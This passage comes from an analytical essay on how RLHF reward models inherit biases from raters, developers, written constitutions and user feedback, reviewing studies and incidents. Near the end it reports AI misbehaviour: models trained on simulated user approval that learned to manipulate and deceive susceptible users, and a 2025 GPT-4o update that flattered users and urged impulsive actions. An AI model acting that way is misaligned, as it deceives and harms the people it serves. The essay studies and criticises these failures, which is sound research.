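Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of an explosion, and the question is who planted the bomb. One version gives no clue to the answer. The reward models had much less in common here. In a second test, on choosing the best continuation of a sentence, UltraRM and LLM-Blender tended to score the stereotyped continuation highest, while several others showed no clear pattern. This variety is roughly what we would expect if each model had learned the prejudices in its own training data, but the models also differ in size, and the smaller ones may not understand the sentences.

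Elle tried to correct skewed rewards in three ways, each of which told the reward model which group's views to represent. One was to add a short self-description by a member of the group to the prompt. None of the three dependably brought the rewards closer to that group's opinions, and most models did better without the addition.

### Do reward models predict some people's choices better than others'?

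Survey answers are an indirect test, because developers train reward models to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Li and colleagues tested nine reward models directly on that task. They paired the answers each PRISM participant had rated and counted how often the reward model scored the participant's preferred answer higher. For each trait, they then measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups.

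Religion produced the widest gaps, from 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. Location gave gaps of 3 to 8 points, ethnicity 4 to 8, and gender 1 to 6. These figures partly reflect the method, which compares the highest and lowest groups for each trait, because a trait with many small groups will show a wide gap by chance alone. RISE-Judge's 10-point gap by religion was within the range expected by chance, but the 7-point gap by location for another model, FsfairX, was far outside it. This test assumes that the comparisons are independent, but each participant supplied many of them.

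Even a real gap may not mean that the reward favours one group's views. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the groups were judging different answers to different questions, and preferences are harder to predict on some questions than on others. Carelessness can also produce a gap. Suppose a reward model picks the answer that people really prefer 70 per cent of the time in each of two groups. If one group records its real preference 90 per cent of the time and the other only 80 per cent, the model's choices will match the first group's recorded preferences 66 per cent of the time and the second's 62 per cent.

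Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion reflect the uneven distribution of raters around the world. They had no records of the raters for these models, and their explanation could fit almost any result. For example, they also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers given as someone from North America, Europe or Asia scored relatively well. They attribute the North American and European scores to users' better access to chatbots, and the Asian score to the many raters who live there. But when the role was defined by ethnicity, "Asian" answers scored below White, Black and Hispanic ones, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of Asian raters.

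The role-play is a weak method. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o role-play individual PRISM participants. GPT-4o's judgments matched the participants' choices far less well than the participants' own repeated choices did, and the simulated participants were much more alike than the real ones. A low score for an answer in a Muslim voice may therefore reflect how the reward model treats GPT-4o's portrayal of a Muslim.

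One comparison in Li and colleagues' results comes closer to a causal test. Two of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, started from the same base model but learned from different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B had larger gaps by location (8.1 points against 5.1) and religion (14.9 against 9.9), but a smaller gap by education (3.5 against 5.5). So the preference data or the training, rather than the base model, probably affects which groups a reward predicts well. But two datasets can differ in their prompts and answers as well as in who judged them, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

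### Can developers repair the gaps?

Li and colleagues proposed a repair that they call Fair Reward Modeling. It takes pairs of answers written in the voices of different groups and trains the reward model to score both the same, while penalising large changes to the model. The training minimises

(1 − λ) × (average squared difference in reward within a pair) + λ × (squared distance from the original model's parameters)

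where λ sets the balance between the two aims. At λ = 1 the reward model stays as it was. At λ = 0 it could reach a perfect result by giving every answer the same score, which would be perfectly equal and completely useless.

The repair reduced the average gap from 5.9 to 3.4 points in the first model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the second, but it also reduced general accuracy. On a standard test of reward models, the second model's scores fell by 9.8 points for ordinary chat, 11 for difficult chat, 5.2 for safety and 8.4 for reasoning. The paper describes this as a "slight compromise", which understates the losses.

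The loss of accuracy also makes the gain harder to interpret, because a reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and so have no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for some groups the model had predicted badly, so the repair did more than add noise, though agreement fell slightly for some groups it had predicted well. These results don't show where the gaps came from, because the repair didn't change the raters or their judgments and might work equally well on a bias from the base model.

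### A test case: African American Language

Dialect offers a cleaner test, since a researcher can change how an answer is written while keeping its meaning. Mire, Aysola and colleagues did this in *Rejected Dialects* (2025) with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. They used fixed rules to translate a standard collection of prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into the dialect. The rules change grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and adjust spelling to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had checked the rules in earlier research.

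All 17 reward models became worse at picking the better answer after translation into the dialect. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For example, one model correctly scored a refusal higher when a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's phone PIN, but not when the request was in the dialect.

The reward models also scored the translated answers 0.4 to 1 standard deviation lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in the dialect. A policy trained on these rewards would therefore learn to reply in standard English. This may be consistent with what speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

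The result was much less clear on text that people had written. Mire and colleagues scored social media posts and transcribed speech in the dialect alongside standard English versions. Six models significantly favoured standard English, nine significantly favoured the dialect, and two favoured neither. This test was also flawed, because the texts were not chatbot answers and came without prompts. Still, the mixed results suggest that some of the strong effect on translated text may be a reaction to awkward spelling and unnatural sentences. The same may be true of the fall in accuracy, which Mire and colleagues could measure only on translated text.

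The experiment shows that the wording causes the difference in score, but not that prejudiced raters cause the reward model to respond this way. Mire and colleagues suggest that it does so because preference datasets contain little African American Language. If so, the reward would be unreliable on the dialect even if every rater respected it, and hiring raters who speak the dialect would help only if they also saw answers written in it.

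### What happens when the feedback itself changes?

None of these studies changed the raters while keeping the prompts and answers the same, which a clean test of inheritance requires. Comparing a model trained on the choices of PRISM's American participants with one trained on those of its Chilean participants would not isolate the raters' influence, because the two groups also wrote different prompts and saw different answers. Finding no difference would be ambiguous too, since a few hundred comparisons from each country may be too weak a signal to shift the opinions that a base model already has.

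The 2026 follow-up to PRISM is more informative because the same people took part twice. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on the original ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled choices, and the other also learned a profile for each participant so that it could adapt to that person's choices. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two trained versions, the unmodified Llama model, and a version given a written description of the participant.

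They preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two. The pooled version differed from the unmodified one only in its additional training, so the participants' choices must have altered its behaviour. It had become more long-winded and more flattering, and it did more to build a relationship with the user. People from many backgrounds reward these traits, which makes them shared biases.

Kirk and colleagues found that learning each person's own choices gave only a marginal gain over the pooled version. What people want from a chatbot may overlap more than their backgrounds would suggest. But 68,371 ratings come to only about 46 per participant, which is little data for learning one person's taste. The pooled version could also adapt to individuals indirectly, because people with different interests ask different questions. And since the participants were disproportionately Western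 and English-speaking, a more varied group might have gained more from training on individual choices.

So the experiment gives good evidence that human choices influence the trained model, but little evidence that differences between people do. It wasn't designed to test whether one group's views displace another's. Both versions were trained with forms of direct preference optimisation, so the result concerns an implied reward.

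### Do raters have stable views to pass on?

All of this assumes that raters have views for the reward to inherit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question quite differently when asked again months later. People without an opinion may still give one to be cooperative, and others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

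Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another with much the same meaning. Among pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 17 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

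It is less clear how common this is in PRISM. The paper counts a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points, and finds that a fifth of similar pairs are inconsistent. It also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs. For both figures to be right, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, yet the 44 that the paper examines closely differ by only 35.

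A rater's scores can also vary while their preferences stay the same. PRISM participants saw several answers side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably get a 50 next to a better one and a 100 next to a worse one. A Bradley–Terry reward depends only on comparisons between answers, and a rater whose scores drift up or down may still choose the same answer every time.

Random choices weaken the effect of raters' biases on the preference data. If a group prefers an answer 70 per cent of the time, but four in ten of its choices are coin tosses, the data will show a 62 per cent preference. Inconsistency is more worrying when it leans one way. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

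Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a bias towards permissiveness, but the way raters use the scale could also explain it. Someone who rates every dangerous prompt at 100 will always be consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Strict raters would then look more consistent even if they had thought no harder about their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing the other raters would produce a better reward model.

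Their most useful finding about inheritance may be that raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistently they judged. If the same holds in PRISM, carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the gaps that Li and colleagues found between groups. The finding also means that a developer can't expect more consistent judgments from choosing raters by these characteristics.

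A rater's circumstances might matter more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under prolonged strain may come to reward different answers, perhaps ones that offer quick emotional reassurance. Suppose rested raters choose the reassuring answer 50 per cent of the time and strained raters choose it 70 per cent of the time. If strained raters make 30 per cent of the judgments, the overall share of reassuring choices will settle at 56 per cent, and collecting more judgments under the same conditions will not bring it down to 50.

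Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have no results yet. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot answers. But an experiment could distinguish their idea from the usual worry about demographics. If strain causes the bias, replacing the raters with people from another country who work under the same conditions would leave it in place, while giving the original raters shorter shifts or less distressing material should reduce it.

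## How much of the reward comes from the developer's choices?

If tiring shifts can change what raters choose, some of what looks like the raters' own views depends on how their employer runs the work. In roughly this order, developers also choose the prompts, produce the candidate answers, hire some raters and drop others, write the instructions, check the work against "gold" answers they consider correct, and decide what to do when raters disagree. Each of these decisions can keep a rater's view out of the reward, and some can replace it with the developer's.

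### Prompts and candidate answers

Raters can't judge how a model should answer a question they never see. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI limited how many prompts it took from each user for InstructGPT and removed those longer than 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. If a tenant had pasted in her whole rental contract, her prompt would probably have been too long, so no rater would have judged how the model should advise her. Google said it picked prompts for Gemini 1.5 to cover its safety policies and expected uses, so its own list of dangers shaped what its raters saw. Anthropic's early raters wrote their own messages to the model, which gave them more control over the subject but not over the answers they had to choose between.

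Preference data can only reflect differences between the answers that raters are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the base model almost always produces secular replies, raters will usually compare one secular reply with another, and the data will contain almost nothing about faith, however many religious people took part.

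Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested how common this is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to each country's population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model. For most prompts, the team prepared the other three to differ on one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

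People's preferences varied widely within every country. The team also had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences at least as secular and self-expressive as the models' lowest scores. When a model produced four answers to a prompt in the usual way, 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models.

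The method partly explains why people's scores vary more than the models' scores. A model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, whereas a person's score on each scale is based on only about seven choices, so chance alone would spread people's scores more widely. The main analysis also leaves out every time someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it misses some of people's support for what models already do. But neither point explains why all the models lean the same way.

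The team also tested whether training could teach a model values that the candidate answers barely expressed. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and replaced the human raters with GPT-4o, which judged answers by a single criterion each time, such as preferring the more traditional answer. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the original on the chosen value only about as often as chance would predict. The team then asked one Llama model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on choices among those answers beat the original around 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

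The artificial rater's preference stayed the same throughout, and only the answers it chose between changed. Lukes would call this control of the agenda, although a developer that samples answers in the usual way may keep religion out of its reward without meaning to. The finding also suggests another reason why, in the follow-up to PRISM, a model that learned each person's own choices did hardly better than one trained on everyone's. The answers may have been too similar for people to show how their preferences differed.

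Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The raters had a wider range of responses to choose from, but they were still limited to what a language model produced when asked for variety.

### Hiring, dropping and checking raters

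Coyne records that when choosing raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75 per cent of the time, though this was not a strict cut-off. Even a mild test like this can change a panel considerably. Suppose half the applicants share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 85 per cent of test questions, while the rest agree on 65 per cent. If the test has 20 questions and the pass mark is 15, about 93 per cent of the like-minded applicants pass, but only about 25 per cent of the others. Like-minded raters then make up 79 per cent of the panel instead of 50, though they may all be giving sincere opinions.

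Careful readers tend to agree with researchers about clear cases, so a developer has a good reason to test for agreement. But OpenAI's test covered sensitive content, where careful readers can disagree. In 2022, Anthropic instead chose people whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. It did not filter them by agreement, and it banned only a small number for very poor work.

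A developer can keep screening raters after hiring them by mixing tasks with gold answers in with ordinary tasks. A rater who can't tell which tasks are checks has a reason to give the expected answer to all of them. A few gold answers can therefore influence a very large number of choices, especially if the rater badly needs the money.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, describe workers in that position. ("Dispositif" is Foucault's word for the texts, habits and tools through which power operates.) Between 2019 and 2021, they gathered 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, mostly with people who worked for online platforms in Venezuela or for a company in Buenos Aires. The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average, while the country's minimum wage was, by their account, worth about $1 a month. If a platform banned workers before they reached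 its minimum payout, they lost what they had earned. One set of instructions said that the client valued workers' individual opinions, and warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be banned without pay.

An engineer at a German company that buys data-labelling work told Miceli and Posada that noise is "what doesn't fit your guidelines". By that definition, a worker who disagrees with the client has made an error. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech for a platform, said that clients would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. Much as standpoint theorists would predict, he noticed something the client had missed, but the client would have marked his answer wrong.

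The Venezuelan workers shared information in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, largely to warn each other about faulty tasks and to pass on guides on how to avoid a ban, including one for labelling hate speech. This cooperation helps workers predict what the client wants, whereas some standpoint theorists might expect it to make them more critical of their tasks. The workers in Buenos Aires also organised and won fixed salaries, which improved their conditions but gave them no say over the labels.

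These interviews are good evidence that workers have reason to defer, but they don't measure how many labels changed as a result. Miceli and Posada found the Venezuelan workers mainly through online groups, and most tasks involved labelling images or moderating content. The task most similar to rating chatbot answers was judging which of two lists of search suggestions was better. Working conditions also vary widely. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and may have felt much freer to disagree.

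### What instructions do to judgments

Experiments can measure the effect of instructions more directly. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa in the table below can be read like Cohen's.

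| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Twenty strangers are unlikely to have come to share a view of hatred during one task, so they were presumably applying the guideline writer's view. A reward trained on their labels would score better on the usual measures, because consistent labels are easier to predict. If the guidelines were slanted, the reward would also inherit the writer's slant, and the raters' backgrounds would show very little sign of it.

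The short definition did not have that effect. A developer who only tells raters to prefer "harmless" answers will probably get mostly the raters' own views. Röttger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even targeted instructions only reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels and did not eliminate it.

Instructions also determine how raters weigh one aim against another. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. A rater following these instructions could approve an answer during labelling and mark down a similar one during evaluation without changing her own views.

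Raters may copy the examples in their instructions as well as follow the rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that workers had written to test language models. On average, 73 per cent of the examples given to the workers shared a single wording, such as "How long did", and about 60 per cent of the questions they wrote had the same wording. The shared wording was usually less common in the workers' questions than in the examples, but in Quoref, which tests working out whom a passage refers to, it rose from 36 per cent to nearly 60 per cent.

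To test whether some wordings simply suit the task, Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students, with and without examples in the instructions. The share of duration questions beginning with "How long" rose from 38 per cent without examples to 68 per cent with them. For the Quoref task, the share using the dominant wording rose from 8 to 32 per cent. The examples apparently strengthened habits that people already had, although ten students are a very small sample.

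The students were writing questions, which leaves more room for imitation than choosing between two answers. Developers do show raters example comparisons, about 100 in one 2019 OpenAI project, but Coyne says the effect of instructions on raters' judgments still needs empirical research.

### Settling disagreements

Developers also decide which judgments to throw away. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT raters to record ties and then dropped the ties from training. Anthropic asked its raters how strongly they preferred an answer, discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

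A rule like Anthropic's can reverse a majority. Suppose 100 raters compare a tactful answer with a blunt one. Sixty prefer the tactful answer, 40 of them only slightly, and 40 prefer the blunt answer, 10 of them only slightly. If every choice counts, the tactful answer wins by 60 to 40. If the developer discards slight preferences, the blunt answer wins by 30 to 20. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap shifts from 0.4 in favour of tact to 0.4 in favour of bluntness, although no rater has changed her mind. The rule may still be sensible if slight preferences are mostly guesses, but the developer decides whether to treat them that way.

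Developers may not use everything raters record. InstructGPT raters marked answers for problems such as insulting a protected group, and Chalkidis found no mention of special use of these marks in training the reward model. A rater who objected to both answers could mark them this way, but the objection may not have affected the reward.

### Whose bias does the reward inherit?

After so much selection and instruction, it may be unclear whose bias a reward has inherited. The answer differs for each of the roles Coyne distinguishes.

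He calls it "extension" when raters merely apply the developer's judgment to more cases. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way when they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If the raters do this perfectly, the reward inherits the developer's biases and none of the raters' own.

Raters can also provide evidence. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category, because the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. If the question is factual, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, the reward should not depend on anyone's outlook, and it inherits a bias only when the raters share a mistake. But when the question is what a community finds offensive, the reward is meant to reflect that community's views, including its prejudices, and an unrepresentative sample of raters would add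 another bias.

Finally, raters can have authority, somewhat as a jury or a small legislature does, if they are a random or representative sample of the people affected. Coyne's example is jury learning, a method published in 2022 in which a model's user specifies which groups of raters should determine its verdicts, and in what proportion. A reward that follows such a panel inherits its leanings by design. Anyone who calls this a fault has to object to the decision itself or to how the panel was chosen.

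The table applies the counterfactual test to each role, on the assumption that the raters perform it perfectly.

| Role of the raters | Replace the raters | Replace the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Reward stays the same | Reward changes |
| Evidence about facts | Reward stays the same | Reward stays the same |
| Evidence about a community's views | Reward stays the same if the new raters represent the same community | Reward stays the same |
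| Authority | Reward changes if the new panel decides differently | Reward stays the same |

Actual projects are rarely this clear-cut. OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't say by whose standard, so some raters may have tried to guess OpenAI's opinion while others gave their own. Coyne thinks such vagueness may partly explain why raters often agree so little. He also warns that a company could select raters who agree with its staff, present them as independent judges, and so appear to pass on responsibility for a reward that it largely determined itself.

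### When a written principle replaces the rater

Using an AI judge gives the developer a more direct influence on the reward. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the judge's choices replace raters' choices about harmlessness in training the reward model. Anthropic argues that this makes the values explicit instead of leaving them implicit in thousands of human choices. This is an advantage because critics can read and dispute a published principle, whereas they seldom see the instructions that raters receive.

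But how a judge applies a principle also depends on how it understands the words, and as Coyne points out, that understanding comes from the text the judge was trained on. Anthropic's early constitution, for example, drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged attention to non-Western perspectives. Which perspectives the judge treated as non-Western depended on its training text.

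In the experiments behind Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had the judge prefer traditional answers in one run and secular answers in another, with the same prompts and the same varied answers. Each time, the trained model moved towards the value that the judge favoured. This came closer to a clean test of inheritance than any of the studies of human raters, and the source was a single criterion that the researchers had written.

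The result probably overstates what would happen in practice, because the same judge labelled the data and scored the trained models, and because it applied only one criterion. The judge also made mistakes. On 120 comparisons that the team had labelled by hand, it was right 86 per cent of the time about traditional and secular values, and 78 per cent of the time about survival and self-expression. Errors of that size mean that a reward can also inherit something from the judge that is not in the principle.

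### Can the public write the principles?

If a short text has this much influence, members of the public could help write it. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They trained a model on the principles that won broad support and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. On a standard test of stereotyping, the public's model was less biased across nine social categories, including age, religion and disability. It did about as well as Anthropic's on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

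So changing who wrote the constitution changed the trained model, and improved it on this measure. But the two models reflected similar political views when the team tested them on opinion-poll questions. This is less surprising given that Anthropic estimated about half the ideas in the public's constitution were already in its own.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contentious prompts, and had compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some of the passages they disagreed with and left others alone. Unlike the study by Huang and colleagues, this exercise did not measure the behaviour of a trained model.

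In both cases, the developer still helped to set the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Coyne considers a similar objection, that raters can't have authority because they answer to the designers who set up the process and so aren't independent. He replies that organisations can delegate power that then binds them. Governments, for example, create independent agencies to supervise their own conduct. A developer could likewise choose the topics and the method, then not interfere once the process is running.

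This shows that public authority over a reward is possible, but not that it exists yet. Independent agencies usually have a law to protect them from the government that created them. A company could offer similar protection by promising, before seeing the result, to adopt it. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI kept the final decision for itself. The trace of public input that Chalkidis identifies in Anthropic's commercial models is a principle on disability rights, added for Claude 3, that most likely came from the work by Huang and colleagues.

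### Pressure from owners and governments

Developers answer to owners and governments, some of whom want the developers' models to lean a particular way. Rewriting the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation, can make them do so much faster than changing the reward, and it leaves the reward unchanged.

Several incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were apparently of this kind. In May 2025, its chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, the company added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line. The company blamed instructions given to Grok at run time rather than the underlying model.

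That is the company's own account, and some evidence suggests xAI also tried to influence training. Business Insider reported in early 2025 that xAI had used internal documents to tell the workers who train Grok to watch for "woke ideology". This guidance could change the reward if the workers' judgments fed into it, but Business Insider could not show whether it did.

Outsiders can partly separate the effects of the system prompt and the reward by asking a model the same political questions with and without the prompt. A leaning that disappears without the prompt came from the instructions, while one that remains is in the trained model, though not necessarily because of the reward.

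In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts or other documentation, so a company might comply without retraining its model.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also require developers who use human labelling to write clear labelling rules that conform to the measures, train the raters, and check samples of their work. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that sufficiently detailed rules could get most raters to follow them, whatever they privately believe. If so, replacing all of a developer's raters would hardly change the political leaning of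 the reward.

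## What does feedback from users add?

Unlike paid raters, users who press the thumbs-up button under an answer haven't passed a screening test or read guidelines, and they have no wages at stake. Their feedback should therefore be free of the pressures that lead paid raters to defer. It may also come from people developers would not have hired. But users choose whether to respond, and they often judge an answer before they know whether its advice worked.

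### Who responds and who stays silent

Thumbs and similar reactions can be very rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of answers received one. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. Someone who looks up a train time and closes the app would probably leave no feedback. Users whose first-day feedback had a higher share of hearts were also more likely to stay. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who dislike the chatbot may therefore leave before they have given much feedback.

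Some products show a user two answers and ask which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce an example from ChatGPT and presume that the choices will train a later reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms only that the company looks at side-by-side choices when it tests a new version, and doesn't describe who makes them. Reading two long answers takes effort, so people in a hurry may well skip the question or click at random.

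Public comparison sites attract a different crowd. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began as a student project at Berkeley. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote, and the site uses the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports over 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by 2026. He compares voting there to democracy, but Arena has no register of voters, and one session in its 2025 data contained 118 votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that slightly more than half of that year's prompts were in English and 26 per cent involved coding, but it doesn't give users' ages or occupations.

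Users' age could matter a good deal. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 British and American participants compare 28 models in conversations of their own choosing. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons over 54. Some of these differences are due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, but chance should have affected all three traits. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruits research participants, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with self-selected voters.

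Developers can also infer approval from behaviour, such as whether a user continues the conversation or returns the next day. All users supply these signals, including those who never press a feedback button. The data still excludes people who gave up on the product or never tried it, and it overrepresents heavy users. The signals are also ambiguous, because a long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that the first answer failed.

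### Early warnings about approval

Before the best-known failure, researchers already knew that approval was a risky target. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that five leading assistants were prone to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. They also found that answers in existing preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that this suggests human judgments contribute to sycophancy.

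In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else.

Feedback from the other 98 per cent of users doesn't override feedback from the susceptible 2 per cent, because a policy adapts its answer to the conversation. If a user's messages reveal that she is susceptible, the policy learns how to answer her only from the approval of people who write similar messages. Since the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how many real people are susceptible.

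### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of this behaviour, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI explains that it trains models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

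An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in what users or raters think. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.8 above it on the thumbs signal. The flattering answer's total reward is 0.24 lower than the frank one's when thumbs have 20 per cent of the weight, but 0.02 higher when they have 40 per cent. If β is 5 and the base model gives both answers equally often, that change in weight raises the policy's share of flattering answers from 23 to 52 per cent.

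OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company's guidelines ruled out sycophancy, but none of its deployment tests measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' misgivings, and later called that the wrong decision.

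The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI judged the model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and will also score better in a trial that counts them.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback.

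All of this comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### Unusual users or momentary approval?

User feedback could favour flattery because the people who click like flattery more than other users do, or because most users enjoy flattery at the time, whether or not they click. In the second case, collecting more clicks would not average out the bias, because most users share it.

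In an invented example, an answer encourages a user to quit her job. Frequent clickers are 10 per cent of users but give 90 per cent of the feedback. After a month, both they and other users like the answer less.

| Whose judgment, and when | Approve of the answer |
|---|---|
| Frequent clickers, at once | 80% |
| Other users, at once | 60% |
| Feedback as the developer receives it | 78% |
| Feedback reweighted to represent all users | 62% |
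| All users, a month later | 40% |

Reweighting corrects the sample, but most users still approve of the answer when first asked. A majority disapproves only when asked later. A developer who weighted every user's feedback equally could therefore still train a model to give advice that most of them would regret.

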